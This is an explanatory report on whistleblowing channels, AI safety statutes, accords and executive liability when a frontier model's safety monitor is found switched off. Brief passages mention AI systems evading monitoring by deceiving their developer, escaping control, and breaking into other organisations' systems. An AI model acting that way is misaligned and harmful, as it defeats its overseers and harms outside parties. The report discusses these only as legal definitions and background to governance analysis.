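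The same missing safeguard could count as either a safety concern or misconduct. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its *Preparedness Framework* as an example of a safety concern, but it lists violations of AI safety law, and intentional violations of its own AI safety policies, as misconduct. If a manager deliberately switched off a monitor to make a service faster, that would be misconduct. If a faulty update switched off the same monitor, users would face the same danger, but the engineer who noticed would probably have a safety concern, which has no deadline. She often won't know which happened. If she thinks the lapse also broke the law, she should say so in her report, because a violation of AI safety law is misconduct even if it was unintentional.

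OpenAI has a sensible reason for the lighter procedure. Researchers constantly disagree about how dangerous a model is, and formal investigations of their colleagues' judgment could make them less willing to argue. Asking whether the right people had enough information is a fair way to handle such a disagreement, but it is inadequate when the company has broken a commitment. If the company has said that a monitor is running and it isn't, someone needs to establish the facts and fix the problem, however well-informed the decision-makers were.

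AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy from any leading AI company. It found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations on the previous version. AIWI praised the new deadlines a little too generously, since they apply only to misconduct. It also found no appeal process, no direct route to the SSC for an employee who disagrees with an outcome, and no separate process for complaints about senior leaders.

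OpenAI improved its policy by moving responsibility for reports from Legal to Compliance. The journalist James Ball, in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, criticised the earlier policy for sending reports through OpenAI's lawyers, who would also have to defend the company if a report led to a dispute. Compliance now manages the anonymous Integrity Line and tracks each concern. AIWI could not tell from the policy how independent Compliance is from the legal department and the executives.

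OpenAI expects its managers to escalate issues promptly, and it asks staff to raise safety concerns that ordinary discussion has not resolved. As at Anthropic, the company is responsible for fixing the problem. OpenAI's subsidiary OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's AI law, and another subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, is responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice. If OpenAI's yearly assessment finds that it has not followed the EU code, it will write and carry out a remediation plan. Regulators can therefore hold a specific company responsible, but an engineer who finds a broken monitor still needs to know which person must respond.

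OpenAI also prohibits retaliation against anyone who refuses to participate in misconduct. Because the policy treats misconduct and safety concerns separately, this prohibition may not cover an employee who refuses to work on a launch she considers dangerous if the launch breaks no law or policy. Anthropic's protection covers suspected breaches, so it should better protect an employee who refuses in good faith and turns out to be wrong.

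### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI

The other developers have published much less. In its January assessment, AIWI listed xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that had not yet published their whistleblowing policies. The Information reported that a company, which it did not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter during its campaign to get these policies published.

The best information on two of these companies comes from a questionnaire by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety. Its *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) reproduces the answers of OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All four claimed that the staff who handle reports can investigate senior management and hire outside experts without asking permission.

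Google DeepMind claimed the firmest deadlines. It said it acknowledges a report within seven days, gives an update within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90, and that an employee can go to the company's leadership or a regulator if it misses one. These deadlines are for answering the employee, not for repairing a model. Outsiders can't check them against a published policy. When asked for one, the company pointed to Google's code of conduct, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) did not count as a public whistleblowing policy.

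The code lets Google staff take misconduct concerns about the chief executive, anyone who reports directly to him, or a senior vice president to the Audit Committee of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Staff can report anonymously, but the code asks them to do so by post. Alphabet's *Code of Conduct* also offers a helpline that accepts anonymous reports, which would be a better choice when a model is already running without a safeguard.

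xAI's answers were the weakest of the four. It said its policy expressly covers violations of law, and did not select breaches of its own safety framework or pressure to suppress safety concerns. It set no deadlines. Staff could report to a manager, the legal or human resources department, or a public authority, but xAI did not list anyone on the board.

| Company | Are breaches of the safety framework covered? | Deadlines for responding | Route to the board |
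|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | "Promptly", with no number of days | A board member receives reports about the RSO; quarterly updates cover all reports |
| OpenAI | Yes | Two business days and 30 days for misconduct; none for safety concerns | Compliance may escalate to the SSC |
| Google DeepMind (2025 answers) | Yes | Seven, 30 and 90 days | Staff may report to a board member or committee |
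| SpaceXAI (2025 answers, as xAI) | Not expressly | None | None listed |

The Institute reproduces no answer from Meta. Meta's code of conduct refers to a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy" that the Institute could not find in public. The code describes reporting channels, investigations and a ban on retaliation, so staff can report concerns, but outsiders cannot see who must act on a safety report. Microsoft's usual channels may work well for safety reports, but a general misconduct hotline needs a way to get an urgent technical report to someone who understands it and can act on it.

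### Whether staff know and trust these channels

Little good evidence exists on what AI company employees think of these procedures. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders for its publication campaign, and *Call on AI Companies Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies* reports that many did not know, understand or trust their company's internal system. One said that even asking about the procedures felt uncomfortable. Another expected using the official channels to lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" more than to dismissal.

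These fears are plausible and point to a weakness in the written policies, whose bans on retaliation are easiest to enforce against visible acts such as dismissal. An employee who gets duller projects after filing a report will find it hard to prove why. OpenAI's policy does name isolation and other subtle treatment as retaliation. AIWI's interviews do not show how common the fears are, because its "many" could mean most of a large group or a handful of people who already had complaints.

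AIWI and Coventry University are running a larger survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover which concerns staff could raise, what stops people from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and which channels exist. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results appear to be public yet.

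AIWI has to confirm that respondents work at these companies without finding out who they are. It plans to recruit through trusted routes, ask questions only an insider could answer, and remove inconsistent responses. It promises to collect no metadata, yet lists "metadata on survey completion" among its checks. The discrepancy may be harmless, but a nervous employee could reasonably want an explanation before taking part.

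Even a large response would not show what share of staff trust their company's channels, because employees choose whether to respond. People with a grievance may be more likely to answer, which would make the channels look worse than they are, but the most frightened employees may stay away, which would have the opposite effect. Nobody can tell from the answers alone which effect is stronger. Comparisons between companies would be even less reliable, and AIWI says it will not rank them.

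Volunteers' answers can still reveal specific problems. If 30 people at one company had never heard of its anonymous channel, the company would have a problem to fix even if every other employee knew about it. To estimate how common a problem is, a company could let an independent body survey a random sample of its staff and publish the response rate with the results.

Figures from outside the AI industry suggest that caution is reasonable. AIWI reports that in 75% of successful whistleblower cases at the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021, the whistleblower had first reported internally. It also reports that people who first reported internally account for 95% of the retaliation cases the commission has documented. If both figures described the same group, people who first reported internally would be about six times as likely to face retaliation as those who did not.

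They describe different groups, though, so that ratio is only a rough indication. Part of the gap probably also exists because an employer can't punish someone for a confidential tip it never learns about. AIWI advises insiders with serious concerns to speak to an independent lawyer before reporting internally. That is good advice for someone who has time, but it fits less well when a safeguard is down and every day of delay matters.

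Restrictions on speaking publicly can also affect how staff see their employer. *The Washington Post* reported that Google DeepMind employees felt intimidated by an agreement not to disparage the company, according to Actualno's *Google сплашва служителите си, за да не говорят за опасностите*, a Bulgarian summary. Dozens had joined an internal discussion group about it. Google DeepMind had told the Future of Life Institute that its agreements limit only public disclosure and leave staff free to report internally or to regulators. Both accounts can be true, because an employee may be free to report internally and still conclude from the agreement that the company doesn't want to hear from her.

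### The three signers

In the invented case, the chief executive reads the engineer's message about the missing monitor and does nothing. Suppose the safety officer and the head of product also do nothing, each assuming that somebody else will act.

Under Anthropic's rules, all three signers would have to act. The head of product is a manager and would have to escalate the matter immediately, even though the other two already have the message. The safety officer, as the equivalent of the RSO, would have to address the report. The chief executive could escalate only by telling the board. He might think the safety officer is handling the problem, but he could check with a one-line reply.

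If none of them acts, nobody makes the findings that would require prompt notice to the board. The board should still learn of the report in the next quarterly update, but that could be almost three months away and depends on somebody having recorded her email as a report. She would be safer filing it again through the formal channel. She could add that the safety officer signed the list of safeguards, so her report concerns his conduct and a board member should receive it.

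At OpenAI, her email would reach Compliance only if a signer forwarded it or she reported the problem there herself. Compliance would then ask whether the right people had made an informed decision. If the chief executive had replied that he had weighed the danger and would keep the model running during repairs, Compliance could accept that and close its review. Because he decided nothing, Compliance would have good reason to take the matter to the SAG or the SSC, which leaves him in a weaker position than even a bad explicit decision would have.

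If the monitor was already off on the day of release, the company may also have misled the public about its safeguards. Anthropic and Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that their policies expressly cover gaps between public claims and internal practice. OpenAI did not select that option in its 2025 answers to the institute, though its 2026 policy invites reports of misconduct it does not list. Based on xAI's 2025 answers, its policy would clearly cover the engineer's report only if operating without the monitor was also illegal.

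## What statutes and public agreements require of companies and protect for employees

If an employee finds that her company has broken its own safety framework, the company may also have broken the law. California has required the largest AI developers to follow their published frameworks since January 2026. New York will do the same from January 2027 and Illinois from January 2028. The European Union has the AI Act and a code of practice that most large developers have signed. In September 2026, the leaders of six American companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump.

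None of these statutes or agreements gives an employee, or even a named safety officer, the power to halt a model. They place nearly all their duties on the company and offer employees mainly protection for reporting. Protection for refusing to do unlawful or dangerous work comes mostly from older employment laws.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Who has the duties | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
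| California's SB 53 | In force | The company | Reporting, with extra rights for staff who manage risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | The company, which must name three contacts | Nothing of its own; older state law applies |
| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act | Starts January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 | The company, which must name three contacts | Reporting |
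| EU Code of Practice | Applies to companies that signed | The company, which must divide the work among its board, executives and auditors | Reporting to authorities |
| EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | In force | The company | Reporting, and sometimes going public |
| White House accord | Voluntary | The company, including an internal team and a board committee | Nothing |

### California's SB 53

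SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest rules apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the law in AGORA, a database of AI laws, requires these large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's internal governance and how the company reviews safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The company can choose its own form of governance, so it need not name a responsible officer or give anyone a veto.

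If a company writes a veto into its framework, ignoring the veto violates SB 53. For example, if a framework required the safety officer to approve every release and the chief executive released a model without that approval, the state could fine the company. The officer could not use SB 53 to block the release, however, because only the Attorney General can sue over a violation of the framework, and only for a penalty.

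A breach of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy may not always be a breach of the law, because Anthropic has a separate compliance framework. A company can also amend its framework and then has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so it could probably remove a veto before explaining why.

### Who can report under SB 53, and about what

SB 53 gives its strongest rights to "covered employees", those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Someone who tests models for biological weapons risks clearly qualifies, but an infrastructure engineer probably doesn't, even if she finds the problem. The definition refers only to employees,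 so it may leave out contractors.

Under the Act, a covered employee can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic only if a model is likely enough to contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that encouraged one person to harm himself would not meet this test.

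An employee can also report a violation of the Act's safety rules, which is usually easier to show because she doesn't have to argue about how many people could die. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the company broke its framework, failed to make a required report, or made a materially false statement about its safety measures. If she finds that a safeguard is missing, it would help to quote the sentence in the framework where the company promised it.

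The Act protects a covered employee who reports a problem to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct it, but it does not list journalists as recipients.

Other staff can rely on section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a METR guide for AI company staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), explains that the law protects any California-based employee who has reasonable cause to believe that their employer has violated SB 53 or another statute. It covers reports to a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to fix the problem. The main gap is that it does not protect employees who report a catastrophic danger that involves no violation of the law.

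### Anonymous reports and updates

SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered employees a reasonable way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must give the person who reported a monthly update on the investigation and its response. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing, though the Act does not forbid it.

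These rules make it harder for a company to leave an employee's report unanswered, but they don't require it to fix the problem. The company could truthfully report each month that nothing has happened. The Act sets no deadline for completing an investigation or restoring a safeguard, and it doesn't make anyone responsible for the repair. The quarterly report is probably more useful than the monthly update because a director who has received it can't easily claim ignorance later, which can affect personal liability.

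From January 2027, the Attorney General must also give the Legislature and the Governor an anonymized annual summary of the reports from covered employees that his office has reviewed. These summaries may provide the first official evidence of how often AI company staff take their concerns to the state.

### Retaliation, refusal and penalties

An employee who sues for retaliation under SB 53 must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to her punishment, even if it wasn't the main reason. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

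Suppose a company dismisses a researcher two weeks after she reports a skipped test, and blames her missed deadlines. A few emails linking the dismissal to her report might be enough to meet her burden of proof. The company would need strong evidence to meet its own, such as warnings about her deadlines from before the report. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees. While the case continues, the court can also grant temporary relief, which could get her job back but would not take the model offline. An appeal does not suspend this relief.

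SB 53 protects disclosures but does not mention refusing to work. An engineer who refuses to switch off a required monitor would have to rely on another part of section 1102.5, which forbids employers to punish someone for refusing to take part in an activity that would violate a statute or regulation. Because SB 53 makes it unlawful for a company to break its framework, the two laws together probably protect her. Refusing is still riskier than reporting, because a reporter needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law, while under the statute's wording a refusal is protected only if the activity would actually break it. A researcher who refuses to work on a dangerous but lawful release probably gets no protection from either law.

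The penalty for breaking the safety rules is up to $1 million per violation, depending on the violation's severity. The maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. The company pays the penalty, and the Act sets none for the executives who caused the violation.

In the invented case, the engineer was working on something else when she found the monitor off, so she is probably not a covered employee. Because the chief executive has authority over her, her message to the three signers is still a protected report under section 1102.5 if the company promised the monitor in its legally required framework. But she has no right to monthly updates under the Act.

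The company must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A missing monitor that has caused no known harm is unlikely to count as such an incident, so the company may not have to report it. The engineer could still lawfully tell the Attorney General about it.

If the monitor was already off on the day of release, the company may also have made a false statement about its safeguards. The Act excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, which may cover what the company published that day. This excuse would be much weaker for any assurance the company gave after the signers had read her message.

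### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois copied much of SB 53, but they treat employees differently. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). None of the ten sections listed in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) is about whistleblowers.

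New York employees will instead depend on section 740 of the state's Labor Law. It protects an employee who reports, or refuses to take part in, something she reasonably believes is unlawful or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It protects refusal better than California's law does, because the employee doesn't need to identify a broken rule and keeps her protection if she makes a reasonable mistake. She usually has to make a good-faith effort to notify her employer before going to a public body.

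The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has a whistleblower section that repeats California's rules on covered employees, anonymous reports, monthly updates and quarterly reports to officers and directors. It leaves out California's provisions on burden of proof, legal fees and temporary relief, and it creates no private right to sue. An employee whose company retaliates would have to use the state's general Whistleblower Act, which the new law amends to protect anyone who in good faith discloses, or threatens to disclose, a violation. The Whistleblower Act also protects employees who refuse to take part in something they believe in good faith to be illegal.

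The Illinois Act's whistleblower section takes effect in January 2027, but companies don't have to follow a framework until 2028. An employee who reports during 2027 that a company broke a promise in its framework may therefore have no violation of the Act to point to, unless the company also made a false statement or missed a required report.

Both states require large developers to give the government the names of three contacts. In the New York State Senate's text of the amended law, the first contact is responsible for receiving inquiries from officials. This is the closest either law comes to giving a named person in the company a duty, and that duty does not involve repairing or stopping anything. In both states, the company can face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

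The Illinois audit rules contain the most promising provision for safety officers. From 2028, an independent auditor must examine each large developer every year and assess the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the rules. An auditor could ask whether the safety officer can stop a release, and record the answer. The company must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The lead auditor must sign the report to certify its results, but no executive has to certify that the safeguards work.

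Two California laws from September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, regulate AI auditors. They don't require AI companies to hire an auditor, but an audit can help a company limit its legal liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). Audit reports will have to include remediation measures. An audit firm also can't assign a former safety officer, or anyone else, to an audit if they were responsible for its subject at the same company within the past 12 months.

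### How the EU code divides responsibility

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the most specific about who inside a company should do what. Companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its chapter on safety and security, according to Kodama and Chen. Meta declined to sign the Code and must show its compliance another way.

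Measure 8.1 of the Code divides responsibility for severe risks into four roles and describes a standard way to assign them:

- **Oversight** is supervising how the company assesses and reduces risks. A board committee or another independent body does this.
- **Ownership** is managing the risks, including the response to serious incidents. This falls to the executives who run the work that creates them, such as the head of research or the head of product.
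- **Support and monitoring** is helping the owners and checking on them. A chief risk officer or similar executive does this, and should not also run the work that creates the risks.
- **Assurance** is telling the board or other independent body whether the arrangements are adequate. This is a job for internal auditors, with outside help where appropriate.

The Code makes the three signers' duties fairly clear. The head of product owns the risk and has to get the monitor running again, and the safety officer has to check that this happens. The chief executive would struggle to argue that the problem belonged to the safety officer, because the Code separates checking on a risk from running the business that creates it. But companies can divide the roles differently if that suits their structure, so an employee would still need to see her own company's arrangements.

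None of the four roles comes with a personal veto. Measure 4.2 of the Code places the duty to hold back on the company, which should go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. If it has not, it may have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company decides who judges the risks.

The Code is also meant to protect the judgment of the people who manage risk. Kodama and Chen list duties to let staff challenge risk decisions, keep risk managers independent, and give them incentives to estimate risk correctly. A bonus for releasing a model on time would be hard to reconcile with the last duty.

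Employees can report problems to the European Commission's AI Office. Under the AI Act, the Commission can formally request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The American state laws rely on much smaller penalties.

### Reporting a breach of the EU AI Act

Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. In their January 2026 guide, Kodama and Chen wrote that in August 2026 employees with contracts under EU law would gain enforceable protection against retaliation.

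The Directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true when they reported it. It covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and they may go straight to a public authority without reporting internally first. If someone shows that she made a report and then suffered harm at work, her employer has to prove that it acted on other, justified grounds. Unlike SB 53, the Directive can also protect people who go public, for example if they reported the problem and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if the public is in imminent danger.

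Under European law, a company must acknowledge an employee's internal report within seven days and has up to three months to tell the employee what it has done or plans to do about it.

An employee's report has to concern a breach of the law, and a company that breaks a promise in the Code has not necessarily broken the Act. The employee should therefore explain which legal duty the failure affects, such as the duty to assess and reduce severe risks. The Directive does not protect a refusal to work, so any protection for refusing depends on national employment law.

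An engineer in San Francisco with a Californian contract would probably fall outside the Directive. The Code may help her slightly more, because its signatories promise not to retaliate against "any person" who gives the authorities well-founded information from their work about severe risks. But the company made that promise under the Code rather than in a contract with her, so she probably couldn't sue if the company broke it.

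### Bills in Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would prohibit retaliation against current and former employees and contractors who report to federal authorities, Congress or their own superiors. The protection would cover reports of breaches of federal law and of failures to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

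That second ground would make inaction itself reportable. If the engineer's message described a danger of this kind and the chief executive ignored it, she could report his silence without having to show that 50 people might die. The bill is still pending, and it would not require executives to certify anything or give employees the power to halt a model.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is about safety duties. Its sponsors introduced it on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Representative Jay Obernolte, a sponsor, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could be ready for a vote in December.

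According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the bill would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the federal government, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their safeguards and governance. These duties fall on the company, though an outside assessor could examine who can stop a release.

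The nonprofit Fathom (2026) supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Such powers would cover weaknesses like a missing monitor that nobody has exploited.

Saxena reported that, according to Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would also federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If Congress replaced the safety duties in SB 53, a Californian employee could still use section 1102.5 to report violations of the federal law. It is less clear what would happen to the anonymous channel and the monthly updates.

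The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut down covered systems, according to *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026). The requirement would cover technical access, but a company can have a working switch and no rule on who may use it. Mondaq reported that California Governor Newsom raised a similar idea in a September 18 executive order, along with the possibility of placing outside verifiers inside AI companies. An on-site verifier might help an engineer more than a switch would, because she could raise concerns with someone who doesn't answer to the chief executive.

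### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). The accord followed several incidents in which AI models broke into other organisations' systems.

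The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four layers of controls that each company should have:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls are working "and that any issues are remediated".
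3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams running the controls and from the auditors, and that also has to "ensure any issues identified are remediated".

The internal team and the board committee share responsibility for making sure that problems get fixed. Presumably the team arranges the repair and the committee steps in if the team fails, but the accord does not specify this. Companies could meet its request to "empower" the team by letting the team take a model offline, or by only letting it send reminders.

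The second layer should catch failures like a missing monitor. If the engineer found it first, the accord would give her little help, because the committee's reports come from control teams and auditors. The accord provides no reporting channel for other employees and no protection against retaliation.

The accord has no penalties or enforcement mechanism. NDTV Profit pointed out that it also doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*.

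There is a reasonable argument that the accord still has force through the companies' boards, but it applies only once a board has set up the committee and started receiving reports. Directors who agree to make sure that problems are fixed, and who receive regular reports about them, will find it difficult to explain why they did nothing. Their legal duties to the company don't depend on whether the accord is enforceable. However, the signatories were mostly chief executives, and the accord gives nobody a way to make their boards follow through.

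## When executives are personally liable for failing to act

An executive who leaves a safety breach uncorrected faces no personal penalty under California's SB 53, which fines only the company. Holding the executive personally liable requires older law, most of it written for companies in general or for other industries. These laws differ in who can bring a case and how much the executive must have known.

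| Route | Who can bring a case | What they have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight duty | Stockholders, on the company's behalf | The executive knew of warnings and consciously ignored them |
| False certification | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or federal prosecutors | A report to investors was false; for a crime, also that he knew |
| False prospectus | Investors who bought the shares | An important statement was untrue; the signer can escape by proving that he investigated reasonably |
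| Negligence | Someone the company has harmed | He took part in the wrong, or unreasonably failed to deal with a danger he controlled |
| Responsible corporate officer doctrine | Prosecutors | He had the power to prevent or correct a violation and did not |

### The oversight duty in Delaware

The oversight duty requires directors and officers to monitor the company's main risks and respond to warnings. Delaware's courts developed it, and it applies to OpenAI's main business and Anthropic because both are Delaware corporations. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State and SpaceX in Texas, so those states' rules apply to them.

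The leading case is *Caremark*, a 1996 decision about a healthcare company accused of paying doctors for referrals. As Mondaq explains, directors can be liable if they utterly failed to set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or if they had one but consciously failed to monitor it. Lawyers call the warnings from such a system "red flags."

Stockholders rarely got far with these claims until *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019, which followed a listeria outbreak at the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries. The outbreak killed people and led the company to recall all its products. According to Midpage's *Marchand II v. Barnhill* (2019), a stockholder accused the chief executive and a vice president of ignoring contamination risks, and the board of having no system of its own for monitoring food safety. The defendants argued that the company had to follow food safety regulations, but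 the Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed, replying that nominal compliance "does not imply that the board implemented a system to monitor food safety" (quoted in Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects*, 2019). By the same logic, an AI company's directors could not defend themselves just by showing that the company had published a safety framework.

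Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, and employees had no formal way to bring safety concerns to the directors. After the first crash, the board largely accepted management's assurances that the plane was safe. In 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery let stockholders sue the directors both for lacking a system to monitor safety and for failing to treat the first crash as a red flag. The parties settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with safety expertise and an ombudsperson to hear employees' concerns.

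These cases should worry an AI company whose safety reports stop at management. They are weaker evidence that directors will personally pay for failing to act, because no director paid any of the Boeing settlement personally.

### Officers owe the duty too

The invented case of the three signers involves officers, the senior managers who run the company day to day. Until 2023 no Delaware court had clearly decided that officers owe an oversight duty. The question came up when stockholders sued David Fairhurst, McDonald's head of human resources, for ignoring warnings about sexual harassment at the company.

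The Delaware Court of Chancery ruled in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) that officers owe the same duty as directors, though usually only for their own area of work. A chief executive's area is normally the whole company. Officers must make a good-faith effort to set up a way of learning about problems, deal with red flags in their area, and report what they see to those above them. They cannot ignore credible information that the company is breaking the law just because it falls outside their area.

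To win a claim that an officer ignored red flags, a stockholder has to get through five steps:

1. Establish the right to sue. The claim belongs to the company, so the stockholder must ask the board to bring it or show that too many directors are compromised to decide fairly.
2. Show that the officer knew of evidence of misconduct.
3. Show that he consciously failed to act on it.
4. Show that his failure was "sustained, systematic, or striking" enough to amount to bad faith.
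5. Show that the failure cost the company money. Any damages go to the company.

Most claims fail because the plaintiff cannot prove bad faith. According to Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019), directors must have known they were not doing their jobs, and the court presumes that they acted in good faith. Even gross negligence, which in Delaware means something close to recklessness, is not enough. The bar is high because directors and officers have to take risks and rely on other people. If a court could hold them liable for every problem they handled badly, few sensible people would take the job, and those who did would spend much of their time protecting themselves.

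In March 2023 the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors because the stockholders had not adequately alleged bad faith, according to Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Claims Against Directors*. The board had responded to the harassment problem, for instance by revising company policies, and the directors did not have to respond well to avoid liability.

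In its *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1*, the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the case against Fairhurst at the outset because the stockholders had never asked the board to sue him. By then the directors no longer faced a serious claim themselves, so they could have decided fairly whether to sue. The decision that established the officers' duty therefore never led to a judgment against Fairhurst.

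An executive who loses an oversight case has less protection than one who loses a case about carelessness. Delaware lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for bad faith. The law firm Mayer Brown therefore warns that directors who breach the oversight duty risk paying damages themselves. A charter can also excuse officers from paying damages for carelessness, except in suits brought on the company's behalf.

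No Delaware court had ruled on an oversight claim about AI risk by May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). In November, stockholders filed a complaint in a federal court in California accusing Alphabet's board of ignoring red flags about AI, according to *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* (Eslinger, 2026). The complaint concerns copyright and biometric data, so even a ruling in their favor may not settle much about missing safeguards against biological weapons.

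### Whether the three signers acted in bad faith

The chief executive read the engineer's message, so a stockholder could show that he knew the monitor was off. The message also gave him credible information that the company was breaking the law, assuming it had promised the monitor in a framework that SB 53 requires it to follow.

The chief executive's silence for one afternoon is probably not bad faith, but it might be if it lasted a month, especially if the engineer had written again. The court in the McDonald's case accepted that a claim exists against someone who has notice of serious misconduct and ignores it. If the chief executive had instead weighed the danger and decided to keep the model running during repairs, he would have a much better defence, even if he had judged the danger badly.

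The safety officer is responsible for the broken promise and the head of product for the service, so neither could easily claim that the problem was someone else's. Reporting to his superior would not excuse the safety officer, because that person already knows and has done nothing. The safety officer would need to tell the board.

Each of the three could still say he thought one of the others was handling it. If he honestly believed that, he was careless, and carelessness is not enough to make him liable. Sending the message to three people therefore weakens the case against all of them. The engineer can make this excuse harder by asking each signer, by name, whether he is arranging the repair. An officer who has told her he is not, and knows the others have said the same, can hardly claim later that he relied on them.

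A stockholder would also struggle to learn about the message. Delaware lets stockholders inspect some company records before they sue, but in 2025 it limited this right mainly to formal documents such as board minutes and papers. The right usually wouldn't cover an email to three managers. If nobody has exploited the missing monitor, the company may also have lost little or nothing that a stockholder could recover.

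### What public benefit status changes

In an ordinary company, directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets directors also pursue the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). OpenAI's main business is also a public benefit corporation.

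This mostly protects executives who act. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Elon Musk's offer to buy Twitter. He argued that Twitter's directors could not have refused so high a price without breaching their duties to stockholders, even if they had distrusted Musk. The directors of a public benefit corporation would have had more freedom to refuse. Similarly, an Anthropic executive who withdrew a profitable model because its monitor was broken could point to the company's public purpose if investors complained.

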